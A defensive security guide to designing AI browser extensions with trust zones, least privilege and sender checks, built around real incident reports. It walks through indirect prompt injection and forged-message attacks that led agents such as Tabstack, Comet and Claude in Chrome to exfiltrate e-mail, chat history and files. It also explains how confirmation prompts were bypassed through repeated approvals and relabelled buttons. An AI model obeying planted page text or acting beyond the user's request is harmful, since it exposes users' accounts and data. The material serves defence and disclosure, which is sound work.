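# Trust zones and least privilege for AI browser extensions: when model output may trigger automated actions

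## What an AI browser extension is made of, and how page text can steer it

A browser extension is a program, such as a password manager, ad blocker or translator, that a user installs to add functions to a web browser. An AI browser extension sends the text of web pages to a large language model and uses the response. Some only summarise the page on screen. Others carry out plain-language instructions by opening pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms, in a browser where the user has already logged in to an e-mail account, a bank and an employer's systems. In *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues analysed seven such extensions, the largest with six million users, and two browsers with the same functions built in.

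An AI browser extension reads text that strangers wrote and can also access the user's private accounts. Most of the security risk comes from having both abilities in one program.

A hypothetical purchasing clerk opens a supplier's page and types "summarise this page and file it" into her extension. The extension writes a summary and files it as a ticket in her company's ticket system, a web application where staff queue work for one another. Each ticket has a category, a contact address for the supplier and a body of text. Someone at the company has also set up a rule that when a new ticket arrives in the category "reorder", the system sends a purchase request to the ticket's contact address without anyone looking at the ticket first. Everyone involved has acted normally. The clerk wanted summaries, the developer built a summariser, and whoever wrote the rule assumed that a colleague had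 typed the ticket.

### The parts and their reach

Every extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension may use. The Chrome for Developers page *Declare permissions* separates permissions for browser functions, such as storage, from host permissions, which are patterns of web addresses. On matching sites, a host permission lets the extension send network requests from its background code and read a tab's address and title. If the developer also declares the relevant function permissions, the extension can insert scripts on demand, read cookies, and watch or redirect traffic on those sites. The pattern `https://*/*` covers every site with a secure address.

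At installation, the user sees a much shorter description of all this. The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project underneath Chrome, gives the example "Read and change your data on google.com". The `debugger` permission needs no host pattern and lets an extension automate any website, including interactions that a script on the page could not perform.

The content script is the part of the extension that the browser inserts into the page. It reads and changes the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's working copy of the page's text, links, buttons and fields. It runs in an "isolated world", which keeps its variables separate from the page's. But the two share the DOM, according to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, so whoever controls the page controls what the content script reads. They also share an operating-system process, so an attacker who takes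 over that process through a browser bug also controls the content script. Lukasz Anforowicz, writing for Chrome's Site Isolation team, advised extension developers to assume that the page may control the script.

For that reason, Google gives content scripts few powers of their own. Chrome for Developers lists storage, messaging and a handful of minor functions. For anything else, the content script has to message the rest of the extension.

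The message usually goes to the background script. In Chrome this is a service worker, which Chrome for Developers defines as an event-based script that the browser runs in the background, apart from any page. The background script can use every function the manifest grants. In most of the products Lee and colleagues studied, it builds the query to the model, sends it and acts on the reply.

The user sees none of that and works in the side panel, a strip beside the page for typing instructions and reading answers. The panel can stay open as the user moves between tabs. It is a full extension page with access to all of Chrome's extension functions, according to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.sidePanel*.

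According to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.storage*, content scripts can read an extension's `local` storage (data on the user's computer) and `sync` storage (data that follows the user to other computers) unless the developer changes the setting. By default, they cannot read `session` storage, which exists only in memory. Lee and colleagues report that all nine products kept at least two sensitive items in storage, such as the chat history or the secret key for the user's account with a model provider.

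IndexedDB, the browser's general-purpose database, is a better place for secrets. A content script that opens it gets the data of the page it runs in, not the extension's, according to Chrome for Developers' *Storage and cookies*. HARPA AI used IndexedDB, but its developers undid the benefit by adding a message channel through which content scripts could request the entries.

### What the browser keeps apart

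The same-origin policy is the basic rule browsers use to keep websites away from one another's data. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so `http://example.com` and `https://example.com` are different origins, and a script from one may not read a document from the other. According to *Same Origin Policy*, a page from the web standards body W3C, the details vary between browser functions, but the intent is always to let people visit an untrustworthy site without that site interfering in their session with an honest one.

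Site isolation backs up the same-origin policy with process boundaries, because the code that enforces the policy and the code that draws pages both have bugs. Chrome puts pages from different sites into separate processes, and a main browser process, which holds the real privileges, checks what each of them requests. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, Chrome has done this for all sites on desktop computers since version 67, and since version 77 the design has also covered attackers who fully control a page's process. A "site" here is broader than an origin because it ignores subdomains and ports, so `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` may still share a process.

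It is realistic to assume that an attacker can take full control of a page's process. Chromium's developers expect determined attackers to do so, and Lee and colleagues found that, between January 2023 and December 2025, at least one Chrome bug that allowed it was published every two months on average.

An extension can bypass both protections. A content script must obey the same-origin policy of the page it runs in, but the background script and side panel are exempt for any site the host permissions cover, according to Chrome for Developers' *Cross-origin network requests*. The clerk's extension reads a page on the supplier's site and then writes to the ticket system, though the two sites could not exchange data on their own.

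The extension also does this under the clerk's identity. The ticket system recognises her by a cookie that her browser attaches to each request. When the extension presses a button in her tab, the request carries the same cookie as if she had pressed it. Chromium's developers do not count it as a security bug when an extension reads or changes data on a site for which the user gave permission, because the permission is meant to allow this.

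Lee and colleagues argue that this crossing used to be rare, because ordinary extensions mostly help with one site at a time, and that AI extensions have made it routine. That probably understates the reach of older extensions, since password managers have long had access to very sensitive data on many sites. The bigger change is in what determines how the access is used. In a password manager, it is code the developer finished before the user opened the page, while in an AI extension it is the output of a model whose input includes the page.

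### One request, from instruction to ticket

The clerk's request passes through these steps, which follow the common design that Lee and colleagues found, with the details of her case filled in:

1. She types her instruction into the side panel, and the panel sends it to the background script as a message. The main browser process relays all such messages.
2. The background script needs the supplier's page. The content script in that tab reads the text out of the DOM and sends it over.
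3. The background script assembles the model's context, which is everything the model will have in front of it: the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the clerk's instruction and the page text. It sends this to the model provider over the network.
4. The model returns text. Part of it may be prose for the side panel. Part of it is a tool call, a structured request for a program to do something. Here the tool call is to create a ticket with a certain category, contact address and body.
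5. The background script carries out the tool call under the clerk's login, and the ticket exists.
6. The result goes back into the context, and the model either makes another tool call or reports that it has finished.

Longer tasks repeat this loop many times. Two products in the study, Nanobrowser and BrowserOS, split the work between a planner, which sets the next subtask, and a navigator, which picks each click. Both products send page text to the navigator. BrowserOS also sends it to the planner, so whoever wrote the page can influence the plan as well as the clicks.

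The weak point is step 3, where the background script joins the clerk's words with the supplier's. Until then, the extension can tell them apart because they arrived in separate messages from separate places. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Chrome for Developers (2026), in guidance for people who build browser agents, points out that models treat instructions and data alike as a single sequence of tokens. A browser records each document's origin and checks it before each access, but the model's context has no such record.

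Many developers add markers. BrowserOS, for example, wraps page text in tags to show that it is untrusted. But the tags are text too, and when Lee and colleagues put matching tags into the page itself, the marking no longer covered everything it should. The model may well have learned to follow such markers most of the time, but nothing guarantees that it will.

This is why indirect prompt injection works. The term means text placed in content that the model will read, written to make it act against the user's wishes. The attacker types nothing into the extension and needs no account with the company. They only need to write on a page that the clerk will open, which could be the supplier's own page or a customer review on it. How often the text succeeds varies considerably between products, but the vulnerability comes from the way the system combines its inputs. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection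 remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* attributes it to a model's disposition to follow instructions, which is also what makes the model useful.

Researchers at Brave, a browser company, tested this on a task much like the clerk's. They gave Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents, a page they controlled and the instruction "Summarize this page." The page also contained instructions in text that human visitors could not see. Tabstack went to another site, typed the conversation history into a form and submitted it without asking anyone, instead of producing a summary. Brave reported the fault on 13 May 2026, Mozilla confirmed it the next day, and by 1 June there was a fix that Brave checked independently.

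That is one demonstration against one product, which had an optional safeguard that was off by default, so we can't infer from it how often such attacks succeed. In exploratory tests, Lee and colleagues found that planted instructions consistently failed when they called for more than one action, but Tabstack carried out three in a row. The earlier failures therefore seem to reflect the products they tested more than a limit on the technique, and a reviewer should not rely on them.

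Brave's second case was Cotypist, a typing aid for Mac computers whose model runs entirely on the user's machine. Instructions planted in a local document changed the words it suggested and could make it suggest the user's credentials, so running the model locally does not prevent this kind of attack. The damage was smaller because Cotypist cannot act, and a person has to press a key before any suggestion becomes text.

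### Confused deputies and least privilege

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it holds authority and can be tricked into using it for someone else. Lee and colleagues apply the term to AI browsers and extensions, but programs without a language model can also be confused deputies.

Chrome for Developers gives the example of an extension that looks up an item's price on another site. In the insecure version, the content script sends the background script a full web address, and the background script fetches whatever is there and returns it. An attacker who can forge that message can read any site that the extension can read. In the safer version, the content script sends only an item number, and the background script builds the address itself. The background script still has the same permissions, but an attacker who forges the message controls only the item number.

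An AI extension cannot simply use this fix. Its appeal is that the user can ask for anything about any page, so the content script sends a page of free text that the model has to interpret.

The principle of least privilege still applies, so each part of a system should hold only the permissions its job requires. Chrome for Developers advises extension authors to request minimal permissions because limiting an extension's privileges limits what an attacker can exploit. The clerk's extension needs to read supplier pages and create tickets. It doesn't need the `debugger` permission or access to her webmail or every other site. Without those permissions, the extension can't forward her mail even if the model follows a planted instruction to do so.

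But the extension has to create tickets to do its job. Even with only the permissions it needs, it can still file a ticket in the category "reorder" with a contact address that a stranger wrote into a supplier's page, and the rule in the ticket system will send the purchase request. Trimming the manifest cannot prevent this, so the developer also has to decide which part of the extension may use the ticket permission and on whose instructions. This is why the extension is divided into an untrusted page zone, a semi-trusted extension zone and a small tool zone that holds the credentials.

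## Dividing the extension into three zones and listing what flows between them

The page zone holds web pages, their embedded frames and everything else that runs in the processes displaying them. The developer should assume that an attacker controls all of it. The extension zone holds the background script, the side panel and the model's context. It is semi-trusted, because the code is the developer's but much of the text it handles comes from pages. The tool zone is the small part that holds permissions and credentials and carries out tool calls.

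Chrome enforces the border between the page zone and the extension zone by running them in separate processes. It enforces no border around the tool zone, since the background script and the side panel can both use every permission in the manifest. The developer has to build that border by sending every tool call through enforcement code, which is ordinary program code that runs outside the model and allows or blocks each call. This protects against bad model output but not against an attacker who has taken over the background script, a case that Lee and colleagues also leave out of their defences.

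### Why two parts are no longer enough

Chrome has split extensions into two parts since 2009. Before that, the main extension system was Firefox's, where extensions ran with the user's full privileges. A bug in one could let a malicious website read the user's files or start programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. But 76% used unnecessarily powerful browser functions, which made their privileges hard to reduce. The paper proposed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome.

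The design relies on privilege separation, dividing a program into parts with different powers so that a fault in the exposed part doesn't give an attacker all of them. In Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009), Barth described much the same division as today's, between content scripts and a background page, the forerunner of the background script. The split was meant for "benign-but-buggy" extensions. Google relied on reputation in its extension gallery and on removals to guard against malicious ones.

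Three years later, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, checked how well this worked for developers who were not security experts. They reviewed 100 extensions by hand and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Only three extensions had a vulnerable content script, so the isolated worlds, which separate a page's variables from the content script's, were working.

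They then asked what an attacker could do after taking over the content scripts that had no such vulnerability. In 38% of these 61 extensions, the attacker could have misused some or all of the privileged part's permissions by sending it messages. AdBlock's content script, for example, sent the privileged part the name of a function to run. The developer intended it to run only a fixed set of functions, but it would also accept the name of one that runs arbitrary code.

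Carlini and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that bypassed the content script. The browser gives page titles and addresses directly to the privileged part of the extension, and the website's owner also writes both.

They concluded that privilege separation addressed a threat that almost didn't exist, because isolated worlds already stopped most attacks by web pages. That conclusion looks weaker now, because isolated worlds don't protect against an attacker who controls a page's process. *Extending a Hand to Attackers*, a later study of the same architecture, reports 59 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions and proposes moving the content script out of that process.

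Language models create a problem that neither the original design nor these repairs address. Of the 50 vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues found in privileged parts of extensions, 20 came from inserting untrusted data into an extension page as HTML, which let the data run as code. Developers could prevent this completely by inserting the data as plain text. That doesn't fully protect an AI extension, because its background script gives the plain text to a model and acts on the reply. The part that handles page text therefore shouldn't also be free to use the extension's permissions, which is why the tool zone is separate.

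### Drawing up the list

Trail of Bits (2025), a security consultancy, describes a suitable procedure in *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way*. Applied to an extension, it has five steps:

1. List the components. The purchasing clerk's extension has a content script, a side panel, a background script, some stored data and a tool that creates tickets. Outside it are the supplier's page, the model provider's server and the ticket system.
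2. Draw a trust boundary wherever a security control stands between two components, or ought to.
3. Group the components that share boundaries into zones.
4. List every connection that crosses a boundary, in each direction, together with the kinds of attacker who could use it.
5. For each one, write a threat scenario, which is a short description of how an attacker could exploit that single connection.

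Step 2 includes the words "or ought to" so that the tool zone's border goes on the list before anyone has built it. According to Tufts University's explanation of data-flow diagrams, separate operating-system processes are one place to draw a boundary, and calls across a boundary often need authentication and authorisation.

A threat scenario can be very short. In 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of large web applications. One row of the resulting table covered connections from the user application zone to the monitoring dashboard zone. In its scenario, an insider with access only to the applications could reach the dashboard's measurements and learn about parts of the system they weren't supposed to see.

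The list also has to stay current. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) recommends that teams that can't maintain a whole threat model at least update the zones, the kinds of attacker and the connections between zones. For an extension, that means revising the list whenever a developer adds a tool, a host permission or a message channel.

### The components that are hard to place

The content script belongs in the page zone even though the developer wrote it. Zones depend on who can control a component while it runs, and a browser bug can put the content script under the page's control. Even without such a bug, the page may be able to read anything the extension sends to its content script. Anforowicz mentions Spectre, an attack that uses a side channel to read data from elsewhere in the same process.

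A developer can still use the content script to strip hidden text from a page, but any check that security depends on must run in the background script. The background script can at least tell which site a message came from. The main browser process checks this information, and if someone finds a new way for a compromised page process to forge it, Chromium treats that as a security bug.

The vendor's own website also belongs in the page zone, though it is more tempting to trust. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome accepted commands from claude.ai, which its manifest listed as a site allowed to send messages. LayerX, a security company, found that the extension checked the site's address but not who was running the script there. Any other extension, even one that declared no permissions, could therefore control Claude and act for the user on other services. A vendor's site may need to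 send the extension a few specific requests, but a request from that site doesn't prove that the user made it. The next section explains how to check the sender.

Other installed extensions also go in the page zone, because every script with access to a page can change it and see the others' changes, as Boodman explained in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* (2010). Another extension can therefore write text into the supplier's page, and the clerk's extension will read it as the supplier's. A malicious extension with broad permissions can do plenty of harm on its own, but the developer is responsible for preventing a less privileged extension from using the AI extension to do things it couldn't otherwise do.

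The ticket system is a website, so its pages are in the page zone even if the company trusts it. It displays text that other people wrote, some of which may have come from outside the company.

A component's zone depends on what it can do, not on where it runs. The model provider's server is in the extension zone because it processes the model's context, and tools that a vendor runs on its own servers are in the tool zone. Sending the context to the model provider is also a disclosure, and the developer has to list it as one. Passwords, cookies and access keys for the user's other accounts should stay in the tool zone and never enter the context.

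The model is in the extension zone too, but the developer can't treat its output like the output of the other code there.

### How far to trust what the model writes

After the model has read a page, its output should be trusted no more than the page itself. Whoever wrote the page may have influenced any part of the output, including which tool the model calls and every value in the call. The enforcement code can't identify the influenced parts from the output alone, so it has to treat every part as possibly influenced.

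Many planted instructions have no effect on the model, so its output is probably safer than the page on average. But a developer may not be able to rely on that.

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the consultancy Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The consultancy's report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes five exploits the testers built. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user had asked only for a summary of a page. One exploit used a fake system warning that contained three accidental spelling mistakes, and the agent followed its instructions. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and didn't act on it.

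This was one exploit against one product in an April 2025 audit, which Perplexity says helped it close the gaps before launch. We can't infer from it how often current models fail, but it shows that a model can reject one version of an attack and accept another that differs only in spelling. A developer who had tested only the correctly spelled version would have wrongly concluded that the model resisted the attack. The filter reduces the number of successful attacks, but the enforcement code still can't treat what gets through as clean.

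Another exploit used two pages. The first contained a fake user message that authorised sharing personal data with the attacker's site, and the agent relied on this authorisation when it read the second. So the output remains suspect as long as the first page's text is in the context, even after the agent moves to a harmless site.

A better objection is that model output can be much narrower than a page. If the enforcement code accepts only five ticket categories, whoever wrote the supplier's page can at most choose among the five. This is an improvement, but it comes from the code, which would limit the page's author just as much if it copied the category directly from the page. The limit also doesn't help the clerk if "reorder" is one of the five.

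Whether to act on the output depends on the least trustworthy text in the context, but who may see it depends on the most private text. The output may contain something from the clerk's chat history or another tab that the supplier has never seen, so even a summary of a public page can be confidential as well as unreliable.

### How small violations combine into an attack

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the same system into four zones. The chat context is the part of the agent on the user's computer, including its conversation history. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's sites and files.

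The chat context and the third-party servers together correspond to the extension zone. Browsing origins and the external network fall in the page zone when the extension reads from them. The tool zone has no counterpart because Trail of Bits treats tools as paths between zones. The three-zone division puts them in one place where enforcement code can check them. The four-zone model has the advantage of separating sites that hold the user's data from sites that an attacker may control. The page zone covers both, so a flow list should name the site as well as the zone.

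Trail of Bits then sorts unwanted flows into four classes:

| Class | What happens | Border in the three-zone division |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the context | Page zone to extension zone |
| Context in | Private data from the user's sites or browsing history enters the context | Page zone or tool zone to extension zone |
| Reverse context in | Data from the context changes something on the user's sites or in the browser, such as a login or the history | Extension zone, through the tool zone, to the page zone |
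| Context out | Data from the context leaves in a request that an attacker can observe | Extension zone, through the tool zone, to the outside |

Injection alone is enough to produce a false summary. The testers got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, using either a text file on GitHub or a PDF. The text file also contained a cover story, so a user who asked for a summary would read that the document was about butterflies. Restricting tools doesn't prevent false summaries, because no tool needs to do anything harmful to produce them.

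Testers combined two classes, injection and reverse context in, to silently log a user in to an attacker's account. Their page contained a "magic link", a web address that logs in whoever opens it, for that account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link. The user could then enter private information, believing the account was their own. The same two classes let an attacker fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites.

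A cross-site leak combines injection with the remaining classes. The planted text had the agent load a page from a service where the user was logged in, which brought private data into the context. The agent then put that data into a web address and opened the address. This worked because the browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests.

Context out is hard to prevent because opening a page also sends its address. Some products allowed requests only to approved sites, but the testers could still leak data through the DNS lookup for a made-up subdomain of an approved site, which anyone watching unencrypted lookups can see. They also leaked data through search terms. A tool that the developer considers read-only can therefore send data out, so it needs its own row in the list.

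The attacker doesn't always need a separate website. In one test, the planted text was in an Instagram direct message. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and sent them out. The planted text and the private data were on the same site, so dividing by site alone wouldn't have separated them.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it tested, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gives no success rates. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests or tell how many products have each fault. The Comet audit is a partial check on these findings, since it names the product and its Gmail exploits combine the same three classes as the cross-site leak.

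### The flows in the clerk's extension

The clerk's ticket involves two classes from the four-zone model: "injection", when the supplier's text enters the context, and "reverse context in", when the extension writes a ticket under her login. The model has no class for the next step, because the ticket system sends the purchase request by itself after the agent has finished. The table therefore includes one flow outside the extension.

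| Flow | Border | Who could exploit it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text, from the content script to the background script | Page to extension | Anyone who can write on the supplier's page, or another extension | Planted instructions enter the context |
| Page title and address, from the browser to the background script | Page to extension | Whoever runs the supplier's site | Planted text bypasses any filter in the content script |
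| A message that looks like the clerk's instruction, to the background script | Page to extension | An attacker who controls the page's process; a script on the vendor's site | The extension carries out the attacker's request as hers |
| Data from the background script to the content script | Extension to page | An attacker who can read the page process's memory | Secrets leak to the page |
| The context, from the background script to the model provider | Within the extension zone, but off the clerk's computer | Someone with access to the provider's records | Private company text leaks |
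| The model's reply, from the provider to the background script | Within the extension zone | Anyone whose text is in the context | The clerk reads a false summary, or the reply contains a tool call she didn't ask for |
| Category, contact address and body, from the background script to the ticket tool | Extension to tool | Anyone whose text is in the context | The tool accepts "reorder" and a stranger's address as the clerk's choices |
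| The request with the clerk's cookie, from the ticket tool to the ticket system | Tool to page | Anyone who influenced the tool call | The ticket system records a stranger's text under her name |
| The result, from the ticket tool to the background script | Tool to extension | Anyone who can write in a ticket that the result includes | Colleagues' private data or more planted text enters the context |
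| The purchase request, from the ticket system to the contact address | Outside the three zones | Whoever supplied the address | The company sends an order to a stranger, and nobody has read the ticket |

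## Checking who is allowed to give the extension a command

The flow list for the clerk's extension includes a message that looks like her instruction but comes from someone else. The background script puts the attacker's words where the user's words belong, and the model treats them as its task. An attacker who can send such a message therefore doesn't have to hide text in a page and hope that the model follows it. Ordinary code can prevent much of this by checking each message's origin, which the browser supplies to the background script. Several widely used products didn't check, or checked too little.

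### What a forged message can do

In a study presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the process that displays the attacker's page. Ordinary page scripts can't use the channel between a content script and the background script, but an attacker who controls the whole process can use it to send messages that look like the content script's own.

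The researchers tried two attacks on each of the nine products. In the first, the compromised process sends the background script a message in the format the side panel uses for the user's instructions. Nanobrowser, for example, started a task whenever a message of that type arrived. Its developers had assumed that only the panel would send such messages, so their code never checked the sender.

In the second attack, the compromised process requests the extension's stored data from the main browser process. The main browser process checks whether the extension's content script is running in the requesting process. The check passes because the extension inserted the script into the attacker's page.

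| Product | What a forged instruction could make it do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobrowser | Read pages, click, type, open addresses, use the chat history | Model provider key, chat history |
| Eko | Read pages, click, type, open addresses | Model provider key, chat history |
| BrowserOS | Read pages, click, type, open addresses, use the chat history | Model provider key |
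| Magical | Read pages, open addresses | Name, e-mail address |
| Bardeen | Read pages, open addresses | Name, e-mail address |
| HARPA AI | Read pages, use the chat history | Model provider key, chat history |
| Vibe | Read pages, use the chat history | Model provider key |
| Sider | Read pages | Model provider key, e-mail address, chat history |
| WebPilot | Nothing | Model provider key, chat history |

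WebPilot was the only product to withstand the first attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it only summarises certain pages, so a forged instruction can't trigger anything harmful. It still exposed the user's key and chat history, because having few functions doesn't change who can read the storage.

With Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, the attacker could freely combine clicking, typing and opening pages. The researchers demonstrated two complete attacks. Using BrowserOS, they took a paper's abstract from a test copy of a conference submission site and sent it to their own server. Using Nanobrowser, they read the user's chat history, had the agent write a phishing email that drew on it, and sent the email from the user's Gmail account. Unlike the text the researchers planted in pages, forged instructions could start multi-step tasks, because the agent planned a forged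 task as it would a real one.

The demonstrations ran on an old version of Chromium with known bugs, so they show what an attacker can do after taking over a page's process, but little about how hard the takeover is. With these products, an attacker who had taken over a page's process could reach other sites without exploiting a second bug. Without an AI extension, the attacker would normally need that second bug to break out of the browser's sandbox, the set of restrictions on a page's process.

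### Checking the sender, line by line

The repair that Lee and colleagues propose for forged instructions takes a few lines in the background script. Adapted to the clerk's extension, it looks like this:

```js
const panelUrl = chrome.runtime.getURL("panel.html");
const ownOrigin = new URL(panelUrl).origin;

chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender) => {
  if (message.type !== "instruction") return;
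  if (sender.origin !== ownOrigin) return;
  if (sender.url !== panelUrl) return;
  startTask(message.text);
});
```

The first two lines work out the side panel's exact address and the extension's origin, which is `chrome-extension://` followed by the extension's identifier. The listener runs for each message from the extension's own parts and first checks whether the message is an instruction, skipping it if not.

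The second test compares the sender's origin with the extension's. A message from a content script carries the origin of the page the script runs in, so a forged instruction from the supplier's page fails this test. The third test requires the sender to be the panel. This excludes the extension's other pages, such as a settings page where an attacker can run a script. If all three tests pass, the task starts.

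The attacker can write anything inside `message`, including a false claim about who sent it, but can't alter `sender`. The main browser process fills in `sender` from its own table, which links each process to the origin it was assigned.

The background script has to accept messages from content scripts because page text arrives that way, but it should treat them only as page text, never as instructions. Messages from websites and other extensions arrive through a separate listener, `onMessageExternal`, which needs its own check.

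BrowserOS shows how a redesign can lose this protection. After Lee and colleagues reported the faults, its developers replaced the background script with a small server on the user's own computer, and the panel now sends instructions to that server as web requests. The researchers confirmed that an attacker's page could also send forged requests to the server, without needing a browser bug. They also report that BrowserOS had addressed the issues they raised, which a reviewer should take to mean the original faults and not the new server. The other vendors had not yet responded when the paper went to press.

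### Closing the storage

To repair the storage problem, the extension blocks content scripts from accessing its storage directly. They request individual entries from the background script, which returns only those that a short list allows.

```js
chrome.storage.local.setAccessLevel({ accessLevel: "TRUSTED_CONTEXTS" });

const shareable = new Set(["theme"]);

chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender, reply) => {
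  if (message.type !== "getSetting") return;
  if (!shareable.has(message.key)) {
    reply({ error: "not available" });
    return;
  }
  chrome.storage.local.get(message.key)
    .then((found) => reply({ value: found[message.key] }));
  return true;
});
```

The first line restricts `local` storage to the extension's own pages and background script. Both can still read it directly, so the developer only has to rewrite the content script. The next line is the list, which here has one harmless entry, the colour theme. The listener ignores other kinds of messages and returns an error for any entry that isn't on the list. For the theme, it looks up and returns the value. The final `return true` keeps the connection open until the lookup finishes.

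This listener doesn't check the sender because it assumes that any sender may be an attacker and returns only data that is safe to give an attacker. The protection therefore depends on keeping the list of that data short. Sider's content script read the user's model provider key to test whether a model was available. Adding the key to the list would have kept that feature working but left the leak in place. Lee and colleagues recommend moving the test into the background script so that the key never has to reach the page.

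Vibe, a complete browser, has no equivalent of the first line, so its developers would have to build the restriction into the main browser process. None of this protects the data from malware that can read the user's disk, so the researchers recommend encrypting the sensitive entries.

### When the command comes from a trusted website

An extension can also let websites send it messages. The developer lists the allowed sites in the manifest under `externally_connectable`, and the browser accurately reports each sender's origin. Knowing what can be inferred from that origin is harder, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome had this problem three times between December 2025 and May 2026.

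Security companies found all the faults described below. Some of these companies sell tools for controlling extensions, so their severity claims call for some caution. The evidence that the faults exist is stronger, because vendors confirmed or fixed several of them and journalists independently checked two.

Koi Security reported the first, which it named ShadowPrompt, on 26 December 2025. For its introductory demo, Claude in Chrome had a message type that passed an instruction straight to the model, and the extension accepted these messages from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA made by an outside supplier, Arkose Labs. An old version was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script as part of someone else's page.

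The user only had to visit the attacker's page with the extension installed. Koi Security claimed that the attacker then had complete control of the browser. It published a demonstration in which a website gained lasting access to a Google account.

Anthropic confirmed the fault within a day. On 15 January 2026 it released a version that accepted only the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. It closed the report later that month but reopened it two days afterwards, because people using older versions were still at risk from the CAPTCHA flaw. Arkose Labs fixed that flaw on 19 February, and Koi Security retested on 24 February and found everything resolved.

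Requiring an exact match was the right fix for that fault, because a rule that accepts commands from every subdomain also accepts them from any vendor whose code runs on one of those subdomains and from any old file still hosted there.

ClaudeBleed, which LayerX reported on 27 April, got past the exact match because the messages really did come from `https://claude.ai`. It required the user to have another extension that ran a script in the claude.ai page. LayerX says this extension needed no special permissions, only a content script set to run as part of the page. The browser gives every such script the page's origin, so Claude in Chrome couldn't distinguish Anthropic's code from the other extension's.

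LayerX claims to have used this to send e-mails, share a private Google Drive file and take code from a private GitHub repository. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but according to LayerX, the attacker could answer through the same channel, and repeated approvals eventually worked because the extension didn't tie an approval to a particular action. Claude still blocked some actions, such as sharing a company's files with outsiders. LayerX says it got around this by changing the labels on the page so that the "Share" button appeared to do something harmless.

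Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already had a report of the same issue and that an upcoming release would remove the message handler. LayerX says that version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept the handler and instead asked for approval in the side panel. This was still an improvement, because a script in a web page can't click inside the panel. But the extension also has an "Act without asking" mode, which skips the approval. LayerX also claimed that an attacker could open a second panel that behaved as if it were in that mode, even if the user had chosen "Ask before acting".

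### A fixed list of tasks, and a click that nobody made

Anthropic then limited the commands the website could send. In July, The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the website could no longer send free-form instructions and could only select one of nine tasks whose wording was part of the extension. Three were practice tasks for new users, and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The last three read the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc with its comments, and their calendar.

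This is the same fix as sending an item number instead of a full web address. The weakness here was that three of the nine tasks opened private accounts.

Manifold Security found that an attacker could also choose the task. The extension started a task when it detected a click on a certain button on claude.ai, but its content script didn't check the click event's `isTrusted` property, which browsers set to true for a real click and false for one generated by a script. As with ClaudeBleed, the attack required the user to have another extension that could run a script on claude.ai.

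In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task in the side panel before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the fault's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. The higher score seems too high, because Manifold demonstrated only that a script could start a task. The result appears in the side panel, where the script can't read it. An attacker would need another way to get the data out, such as an e-mail with planted instructions that the Gmail task then reads. A forged click would let them choose when Claude opens that e-mail.

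Manifold reported a second fault. The side panel took its permission mode from its own web address, so an address with a certain setting opened the panel in "Act without asking" mode with no consent screen. In July, only the extension could build such an address. According to TechRadar, Anthropic intended it only for scheduled tasks.

Anthropic acknowledged both reports on 22 May, the day after receiving them, and then closed both. It said it was already tracking the first under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It also said the extension used the behaviour described in the second only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. The internal report on the first fault was nevertheless marked as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 itself and found both faults still there. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

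The extension left beta at the end of August (GadgetBond, *Claude in Chrome is out of beta*, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic added a separate check that compares each sensitive action with the user's original request, according to Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets*. Clubic presents this as a response to the July findings but doesn't mention a check on clicks. The comparison may help against planted text but is less likely to help against a forged click, because the attacker has chosen the request and the actions will match it.

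### The same fault in other browsers

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The user must already have installed a malicious extension with permission to change pages and network traffic. *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, explains that each assistant accepted commands from a trusted web page or component, and that the malicious extension altered that page's traffic so that its own code ran there.

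The details differed by product:

- In Chrome, Weizman reached the component that runs Gemini. He could read local files and take screenshots, and potentially use the camera and microphone. Google fixed the fault in version 143.0.7499.192.
- Comet trusted several of Perplexity's addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. This resembles the subdomain rule in ShadowPrompt. In the demonstration, the agent opened the test account's inbox, summarised the last five e-mails and sent the summary to another address.
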